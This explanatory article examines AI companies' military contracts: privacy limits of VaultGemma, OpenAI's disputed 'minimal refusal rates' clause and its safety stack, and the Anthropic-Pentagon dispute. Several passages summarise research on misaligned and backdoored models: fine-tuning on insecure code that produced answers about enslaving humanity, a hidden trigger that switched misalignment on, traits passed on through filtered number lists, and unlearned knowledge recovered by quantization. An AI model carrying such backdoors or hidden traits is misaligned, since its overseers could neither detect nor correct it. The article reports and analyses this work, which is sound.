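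*VaultGemma* (2025), a Google technical report, describes an open-weight model with 1 billion weights. The model's differential privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To keep the noise tolerable, Google averaged it over about 518,000 sequences at each of 100,000 steps, on 2,048 specialised chips. Google then tested roughly a million samples of the training text by giving the model 50 tokens from each and comparing its continuation with the original. It found no memorisation, even when it counted near-matches, whereas all of its earlier Gemma models without this protection had shown some.

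That result surprised Diwan, Wang and Alabi at the University of Illinois. They argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test fits the guarantee for single records but probably missed the sequences a model is most likely to memorise.

The protection also made the model much weaker. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google's team says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as unprotected models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that on average 43.2 per cent of VaultGemma's writing on AI topics was factually correct, against 51.9 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. On science, the figures were 39.5 and 50.4 per cent. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe,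 so the privacy protection may not account for the whole gap.

The guarantee has a more serious weakness for military use, because it covers one sequence at a time and secrets get repeated. Suppose k reports mention the same agent. Taking them out one by one changes the odds by a factor of up to e^ε each time, so the bound for all of them together is e^ε multiplied by itself k times, or e^(kε). With ε = 2 it grows like this:

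| Reports containing the secret (k) | Largest factor by which they can raise the odds, e^(2k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 7.4 |
| 2 | about 55 |
| 5 | about 22,000 |
| 10 | about 485 million |

Suppose a model trained without the agent's name has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving it in answer to a certain question. If the name was in one report, the guarantee keeps the chance below about eight in a billion. If the name was in ten reports, the guarantee allows a chance of nearly one half, which is no protection. The allowance δ also grows, from about one in 9 billion to about one in 120.

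This is an upper bound, so a model might still not reveal the name. But the guarantee was the reason for accepting a weaker model, and it no longer guarantees anything. VaultGemma has this weakness too. The VaultGemma team points out that repeated sequences count separately, and some documents could enter its training mixture up to seven times. For a short document with seven copies, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

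The department could require stronger protection. To keep the factor at 7.4 for a secret that appears in ten reports, it would need an ε of 0.2 for each report, and therefore much more noise. It could instead treat all reports that mention the same secret as one unit, but somebody would have to find them all, including the ones that refer to the agent only as "the engineer". Treating a whole compartment as the unit would give excellent protection, but the model would learn almost nothing specific from it, which would defeat the purpose of the training.

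With differential privacy, a model can learn what thousands of reports have in common, such as their format, abbreviations and style, without learning who the agent is. The military's case is easier than Google's in one way, because the public web text doesn't need protecting from soldiers, so the noise could be added only in the classified stage of training. But Google spread its noise over half a million sequences, and a compartment with 5,000 reports can't supply nearly that many.

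### Taking a secret out again

If the department discovers after training that a report should not have been in the data, it can try to remove the report's influence, which researchers call unlearning. The reliable method is to retrain without the report, starting from a copy of the weights saved before the model was trained on it. Other methods take less computation and adjust the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answer.

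The unlearning methods that need little computing tend to hide knowledge more than they remove it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the same weights with less precision, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83 per cent. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that some further training recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy on supposedly forgotten facts.

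A user who can only type questions has fewer options than these researchers had, but the department still couldn't justify lowering a model's label based on such methods. Adapters help more, because the department could delete the affected adapter and retrain only that one.

### Leaks to the public and leaks between colleagues

Secrets turning up in the public ChatGPT, a common fear about the plan, is the easier danger to control if the department follows the design it described. The classified copy would have different weights on a different network. The public model could not reveal what was in the HARBOUR files because it would not have been trained on them. For a secret to get out this way, somebody would have to steal the weights, carry training material back to the company, or break the rule against moving information to a less classified system. Guards, clearances and air gaps exist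 to prevent this. Theft of the weights would be very serious because the thief could question the model for years unnoticed. A model's behaviour can also pass to another model through its outputs, a subtler route that matters for models a company trains to refuse less.

Specialists think leaks between military users are harder to prevent, because every user has a valid login and is supposed to ask questions. An answer that reveals an agent from another compartment may look like good analysis. A retrieval system can show which report an answer came from and record that the analyst opened it, but a trained model usually can't show where its information came from, so neither the analyst nor a security officer may realise a leak has happened.

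Compartments exist because people with clearances sometimes leak, so it matters if a model reveals a secret even to a cleared colleague. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior air national guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group. A shared model would let someone like him ask about subjects far outside his job, and he could then make public any secrets it revealed.

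For most work, the department could get much of the benefit at less risk by training models on unclassified or invented reports to teach them vocabulary and format, and using retrieval to supply the actual secrets. Its planned trial with unclassified data could show how much benefit this approach loses. The trial should compare the trained model with an untrained one that has a good retrieval system, since a trained model may beat a model with no documents and still add little to what retrieval provides. The department could also plant invented secrets in the trial data, some in one report and some in ten, and have people without access to the data try to extract them from the model.

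## OpenAI's military contract: a model asked to refuse less

When a company adapts a model for soldiers, it changes the model's behaviour. Those changes, like military secrets, could pass into the public version, which the same company continues to train. How closely companies' military and public work are connected was mostly guesswork until September 2026, when the Pentagon had to release papers from four contracts it had signed with AI companies in 2025.

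The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 14 July 2025. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for intelligence, combat and office work. OpenAI's award had come first. DefenseScoop reported in June that it was a prototype agreement, which lets the Pentagon bypass many of its usual purchasing rules. The ceiling is a poor guide to what OpenAI earned, since the department committed $1,999,998 at the start, about 1 per cent of the maximum, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

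### Engineers, test data and briefings

The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 heavily redacted pages. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four agreements set up an exchange of information. The companies take part in war games, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief it on how their models perform and what the next ones may be able to do. In return, they may receive test data, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI.

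The test data is the channel most likely to affect how a model behaves. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, for example 500 invented patrol reports that a model has to summarise. Engineers adjust the model, run the benchmark, and keep the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the model does more of whatever the scoring rewards, even if no one trained it on the test questions. If a refusal counts as a failed task, the model will refuse less.

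The contracts allow the Pentagon to brief people at the companies on operations and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". That phrase could cover decisions about general models as well as military ones. The contracts also list "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as a hoped-for result of the exchange, without distinguishing a government variant from the model a company sells to everyone.

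An amendment of 27 February 2026 also lets OpenAI place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world. An engineer there would learn things about the model that no test reveals, such as that it confuses two similar ship names. She could not tell a colleague in San Francisco without a security clearance which ships, but she could probably tell him to work on how the model handles similar names. Sharing this kind of lesson would improve the public model too, and seems unobjectionable. She might also learn which refusals annoy officers most.

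Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department, and that this casts doubt on the limits companies say they impose. The papers support her first point better than her second. "Autonomous systems" can mean software that completes a task unsupervised, or an unarmed drone, so a company could agree to refine models for them and still refuse to build weapons that choose their own targets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected more to the companies' promise to forecast the risks of their own future models. She called it a conflict of interest because the companies also sell those models.

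### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The papers included a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that expanded the 2025 deal. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reproduces part of it. OpenAI's deliverables included the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The contract defined mission models as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

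A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed contracts and had told it to leave out drafts. None of the pages it received was marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the case confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the clause was the signed and executed contract.

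Hours later, after The Intercept had also approached OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then said the document might have been a draft, but he was not sure what it was. He promised an explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

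OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the department proposed the clause, OpenAI rejected it, and the department removed it before anyone signed. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would also be true if an earlier contract had contained the phrase and a later contract had replaced it.

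Neither side appears to have released the final text since. The next version of the contract, dated 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government has blacked out everything under it. The government's lawyer confirmed the earlier document, then withdrew the confirmation. Officials do sometimes send the wrong file, and drafts often lack a "draft" stamp, but the government could settle the matter by releasing one page with the sensitive words removed. For now it is safe to conclude that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but it remains unproven whether OpenAI accepted, even for three weeks in February.

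The request for a model that refuses less often is not as remarkable as the confusion around it. Anthropic had built Claude Gov to refuse less with classified material, and there are good reasons to want this. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT how to prioritise targets for drone strikes, it declined. That is the right response to an anonymous member of the public, but an air force planner asks such questions as part of the job.

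"Minimal" is also a poor specification. A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines, so it depends on which requests someone chooses to count. A model that declines 2 of 1,000 test prompts has a refusal rate of 0.2 per cent whether both were requests to translate a captured manual or to compile files on American protesters. The first kind of refusal is a nuisance and the second is a valuable safeguard. The clause, as released, set no number and did not distinguish mistaken refusals from deliberate ones. Khlaaf thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant a model that no longer refuses requests because of their military vocabulary, but nothing in the released wording would have required the department to accept that milder reading.

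### OpenAI's account of its classified agreement

OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which claims the deal has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". OpenAI listed three uses it would not allow: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring of citizens.

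It gave four reasons to believe these limits would hold.

OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices, which are computers inside equipment such as drones. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which is plausible for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send their coordinates to a weapon that needs no language model. The cloud rule doesn't prevent this, so any restriction on it has to come from the contract.

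OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the safeguards around the model. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the stack is to include classifiers, smaller programs that inspect each prompt and block those that seem to cross one of the limits. OpenAI may also fine-tune the model so that it does not readily comply with such requests. These safeguards would differ from Claude Gov's monitor, which records risk scores but cannot intervene. OpenAI says it can run and update the classifiers itself, and so verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. It has not explained how that works on a classified network whose contents most of its staff are not allowed to see.

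The third safeguard, cleared staff, may be part of the answer. OpenAI engineers with security clearances are to help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company has not said how many cleared staff there will be, what they can look at, or whether a use has to wait for their approval. An employee who saw a forbidden use might not be allowed to describe it to the uncleared superiors who would have to decide whether to end the contract.

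The fourth is the contract, and the two paragraphs of it that OpenAI published are weaker than the company's list of limits. They let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". They bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes that policy itself, and the clause doesn't prohibit anything where none of the three requires human control.

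OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubted this for the weapons rules and wrote on X that the department can change its own policies whenever it wants. The surveillance terms did seem to him to fix current law in place. The published wording mostly supports him on weapons. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before use, but the sentence about human control has no date.

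### The change of 2 March

The original text on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". This left a gap, because data that a phone app has sold to a broker is arguably no longer private. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the law allows the government to buy such data. Legal experts later saw the same loophole in Google's deal.

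After several days of protest, some of it from OpenAI's own employees, chief executive Sam Altman reworked the terms with Emil Michael at the Pentagon. Under the new terms, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said the department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

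The new terms are a clear improvement, since they mention purchased data, which the first version omitted. But they prohibit only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. An unnamed former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card right there" (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026). Suppose an analyst looking for one foreign agent buys the location records of every phone that passed through a port, and 5,000 of the phones belong to Americans. She has not set out to monitor those Americans. US agencies call this "incidental" collection and have long treated it as lawful.

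The promise about the NSA is harder to assess because it is not in the language OpenAI published. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said he did not believe the contract contained it, because such a promise would keep the model away from urgent intelligence work, such as work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that only releasing the contract would settle such questions. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from releasing the contract because the contract covers a classified system. When Axios reported the new terms, nobody had formally signed them. The latest OpenAI contract document that The Intercept has described predates those terms.

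### "Safety theater"

In a 1,600-word memo to his staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the deal as "safety theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect little. He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", according to The Decoder's summary of the memo, *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI’s Pentagon deal as safety theater*. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Amodei had just lost a contract to OpenAI, but a researcher there had reached much the same conclusion. Leo Gao, who works on keeping models in line with human intentions, publicly called the extra terms "window dressing" on an agreement to allow all lawful uses.

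OpenAI answered that its critics trusted contracts too much. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that Anthropic had relied mainly on its usage policy because its classified models had reduced safeguards, and that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said any supplier would depend to some extent on how the department interpreted the terms. Both are right about that. The court record on Claude Gov shows that Anthropic could do little to enforce its policy, and a classifier that blocks a prompt gives more protection than a clause nobody can check.

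The argument works only if OpenAI is allowed to block what it wants to block. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the two sides cared so much about the phrase "all lawful use" because they believed it would make it illegal to design safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. If that is correct, then in the cases that matter, such as the analysis of purchased data, OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack contradicts the department's right to every lawful use. The contract may settle which prevails. The "System Oversight" section of the February amendment would be a natural place to do so, but the government redacted all of it.

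Mulligan also weakened OpenAI's case when asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercial data on Americans at scale. She replied that it had no legal authority to do so, but The Intercept pointed out that it had already done so, for example when the Defense Intelligence Agency bought phone-location data without a warrant. She gave a different, accurate answer during the same round of questions, conceding that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets".

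In his own defence, Altman wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government. At a staff meeting on 3 March he told employees, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the department would listen to OpenAI on what the technology can do, but did not want its opinion on whether a strike was a good idea. That division of labour is defensible in a democracy, but it is hard to reconcile with a safety stack that can refuse prompts, since each refusal would be a small operational decision.

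### Can a military model's behaviour reach the public one?

Nobody outside the two organisations can tell how far OpenAI's military model differs from ChatGPT. Two lines of research from 2025 bear on whether training a variant to refuse very little could also change its other behaviour, and whether the change could then spread to other models.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) studied the first kind of spread. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general models, on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were "misaligned", which included wanting to enslave humanity and giving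 users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

The team's comparisons matter more for a military model than the headline number. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same bad code but did not become misaligned elsewhere. The team also tested a "jailbroken" model, made using others' method of fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests. It agreed to far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model did, but showed much less of the strange behaviour on unrelated questions.

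A variant trained to refuse less resembles the jailbroken model. If its training examples make clear that the user is a military planner with a legitimate task, it also resembles the model trained on the computer-security class examples. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the fear that such a variant would become generally malicious. It better supports the worry that a model learns something about its role from each example, and that engineers who leave the context out of their data may teach it more than they intend.

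In a less reassuring test from the same paper, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a particular marker. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent. Researchers have therefore already produced the kind of hidden trigger that the Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov might miss.

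Later work has confirmed the effect and made it look more fixable. The team's expanded paper in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), found misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, showed that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model. A general model gets far more corrective training than that before release.

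### Traits hidden in number sequences

The second kind of spread is from one model to another. Companies often train a new model partly on text written by an older one, and in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested what else the new model picks up from such text. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the fine-tuning.

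It also worked with nastier traits. The researchers made a misaligned "teacher" by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. They then trained students on either its worked solutions to maths problems or its number lists, after removing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists. The students gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to about a tenth of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the control students.

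Filtering doesn't help because the signal isn't in the meaning of any one example. The paper includes a proof that explains why, at least for small changes. Call the starting weights w, and suppose the teacher's weights have moved a little, to w + d. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. A student learning to copy those outputs adjusts its weights in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

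d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step cannot move it away from the teacher's change. The student moves some way towards that change unless the outputs do not depend on d at all, whether the prompts are about owls, numbers or aircraft maintenance.

The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, because otherwise d is an unrelated direction in the student. The experiments were consistent with this. GPT-4.1 nano passed its traits to copies of itself but not to Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, although they are sold as different models. An OpenAI developer told the researchers that the two had started from the same initial weights, which an outsider could not have guessed from their names.

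*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) suggests that a shared base model is not always necessary. The researchers took ordinary collections of better and worse answers, of the kind companies use for fine-tuning, and used another model's scores to select the examples that favoured a chosen trait. Models trained on the selection picked up the trait even though no single example displayed it, and this worked across models of different designs. The researchers selected the data deliberately, but a company could do something similar by accident if it used a military variant to grade training examples for its public model.

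### What a leak would require

For a military model's readiness to comply to reach the public version this way, several things would have to go wrong together.

A variant with clearly different behaviour would have to exist, and whether OpenAI has one is disputed. The fine-tuning that OpenAI described in March would make the model refuse more in the forbidden areas. The requirement that the variant share a base with the general model is easy to meet, since variants usually do.

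The general model would then have to be trained on the variant's answers or its grades of other answers, or be built by further training the variant's weights. Classification rules should prevent this once a model has learned from secret files, just as they should keep memorised facts out of the general model. They would not apply to a variant that a company tuned in its own offices on invented reports. OpenAI's promise not to train public models on data from GenAI.mil covers what soldiers type there, but it isn't clear that it would cover text the company generated while testing a variant before delivery.

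The trait would also have to persist when the teacher's output was mixed with other training data. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned their students only on the teacher's output. We cannot tell from the owl result how much of the preference would have remained if those 10,000 lists had been 1 per cent of a million examples, with the rest drawn from other sources. Finally, the company's tests would have to miss the change before release. They would probably catch a public ChatGPT that suddenly helped to rank targets for air strikes, but they might miss one that was slightly more willing to profile a private citizen.

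There is no public evidence that any of this has happened at OpenAI or elsewhere. It would be hard to recognise from outside, because companies often loosen and tighten the refusals of their public models for commercial reasons. The more direct route, in which engineers reuse a method from the military variant on the public product, is more likely because ordinary customers also complain about refusals. It needs no hidden signal, and a filter on training data would not stop it. A company could guard against both routes by recording which model produced or graded each batch of training data and which team wrote the examples, and by letting an outside auditor with a security clearance compare the records for the two versions. Neither OpenAI's published terms nor the unredacted parts of the contracts that The Intercept describes mention such a check.

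## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits

OpenAI announced its classified agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department would not accept either limit from a supplier. The penalties against Anthropic extended well beyond the military. Within a week the Treasury and the federal mortgage regulator had dropped Claude, and companies that sold anything to the armed forces had to work out whether they could still use it. Two federal courts have since ruled on the penalties and reached opposite results.

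### What the clause would have changed

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

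On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand from one company to all of them. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services by 8 July. In the section's heading, he presented the policy as replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

The clause mattered because American law largely allows both autonomous weapons in war and the analysis of purchased data about Americans. If Anthropic had accepted it, the company's two limits would have applied only where the law or the department's own policy matched them.

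Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael argued over this by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 and exchanged drafts of the contract. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found the emails respectful throughout. In public, both sides were blunter. Amodei published a long essay in January warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

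### The Pentagon's case

The department's argument is about who answers for military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the department's budget, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Many people who dislike his tone would still agree that a private company should not decide which lawful orders soldiers can carry out.

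A limit can also cause trouble even if no one enforces it, because terms like "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" are vague. Suppose a ship's crew wants software that ranks approaching boats and opens fire faster than a person could. Before relying on Claude, the officers would have to decide whether this counted as autonomous warfare and whether Anthropic's lawyers would agree. They might then have to plan without a tool they could legally use.

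As an example of how this could work in practice, Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, and Lin understood it that way. But the offer also gave the department its best argument, because no commander wants to call a software company during an attack. In his risk memorandum, Michael called it a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

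An Anthropic executive then asked about the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Officials already worried about a company veto could easily have taken the question as a first attempt to use one, even though Amodei said Anthropic had no objection.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more moderate version of the government's case. He filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the military unsure of what it has bought.

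### Anthropic's case

Anthropic first argued that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people before anyone noticed. The company had concluded this from training and testing the model. On 15 January Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including the ways they fail. On this view, Anthropic was acting like a manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes but leaves the buyer to decide what to build.

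On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. The rules on buying data date from a time when a person had to read what an agency bought. If an analyst needed one day to work out a person's habits, friends and place of worship from a year of location records, 1,000 analysts would need about four years to cover a million people. Many copies of a model could finish within days. The law would be the same, but most of those people would lose the protection that came from the amount of work involved. Anthropic also feared that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user had intended.

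Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it wanted a veto over military operations was that Amodei had repeatedly told the Pentagon the company would help it move to another supplier. A company that wanted such control would be unlikely to help replace itself. But the offer was less useful to the Pentagon than it sounds, because Claude was already running on classified networks and replacing it would take months.

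Anthropic's two kinds of argument are not fully consistent. If the problem with autonomous weapons is reliability, the limit should lapse once a better model passes the tests. But Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei called for "bright red lines" on how democracies use AI in his January essay. Those are political judgements, and a more reliable model would not change them. A company is entitled to hold them and to refuse a sale because of them. Still, Michael had some reason to doubt that Anthropic was only giving a manufacturer's warning about its product.

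### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering. He said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

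If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without limits. The two threats contradict each other because they treat Claude as both a security risk and essential to national defence.

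On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

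Michael finished his four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that Hegseth had used two separate laws, which led to two lawsuits in different courts. The designation normally goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

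On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letters, Michael emailed Amodei with new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. The talks failed, and on 5 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

### Civilian agencies cut off Claude

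Most of the agencies that obeyed Trump's order had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI service, the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage lending, ended all use of it. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

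More agencies stopped or restricted their use of Anthropic's AI in the first week of March. The Treasury ended its use, Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads paused work involving it. Health and Human Services moved to disable its business version of Claude, and Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance is received". NASA, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also removed or restricted Claude.

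None of these agencies had found anything wrong with Claude, and they acted because President Trump had told them to. The government's records in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before the dispute. The separate government version of Claude made no difference, because Trump's order covered Anthropic and all of its technology, regardless of model or user.

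The measures also hurt Anthropic's business with private customers. One of its partners replaced Claude with a rival's model for work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic had a strong incentive to estimate high, but the government offered no figures to contradict it. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin had suspended the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of the effect they would have had.

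Hegseth's ban on contractors had the weakest legal basis of all. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's briefing, lists their assurances in court that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. But Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and his lawyers would not agree to a court order against it. A contractor therefore had to choose between relying on a lawyer's statement and obeying the cabinet member who controlled its next contract. Lin observed that the department could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to hire companies that ignored it.

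### The ruling in California

Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties. It had unusually direct evidence, because Trump and Hegseth had attacked its ideology and "arrogance" when they announced them. Michael's memorandum also listed an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused the clause without criticizing it publicly, and Lin held that the government had not proved this.

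The government argued that if speech had been the problem, Michael would not have kept negotiating afterwards. That is a fair point, but Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same emails, reasoning that an official who really expected sabotage from Anthropic would not have been about to sign a contract with it. She saw a private negotiation that was going well alongside a public punishment meant as an example to others. The emails could also fit a cruder explanation, that the department used the designation to pressure Anthropic during the talks. That wouldn't have helped the government either, because Congress did not create the designation power as a bargaining tool.

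Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress wrote the law in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. It applies to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Lin concluded that this meant covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. She also noted that the statute gives Hegseth no power over other agencies.

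The department had also skipped several safeguards. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. The statute requires the secretary to decide that no milder measure would work and to explain that decision to Congress. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters that asserted that no milder measure would work but didn't discuss any alternatives.

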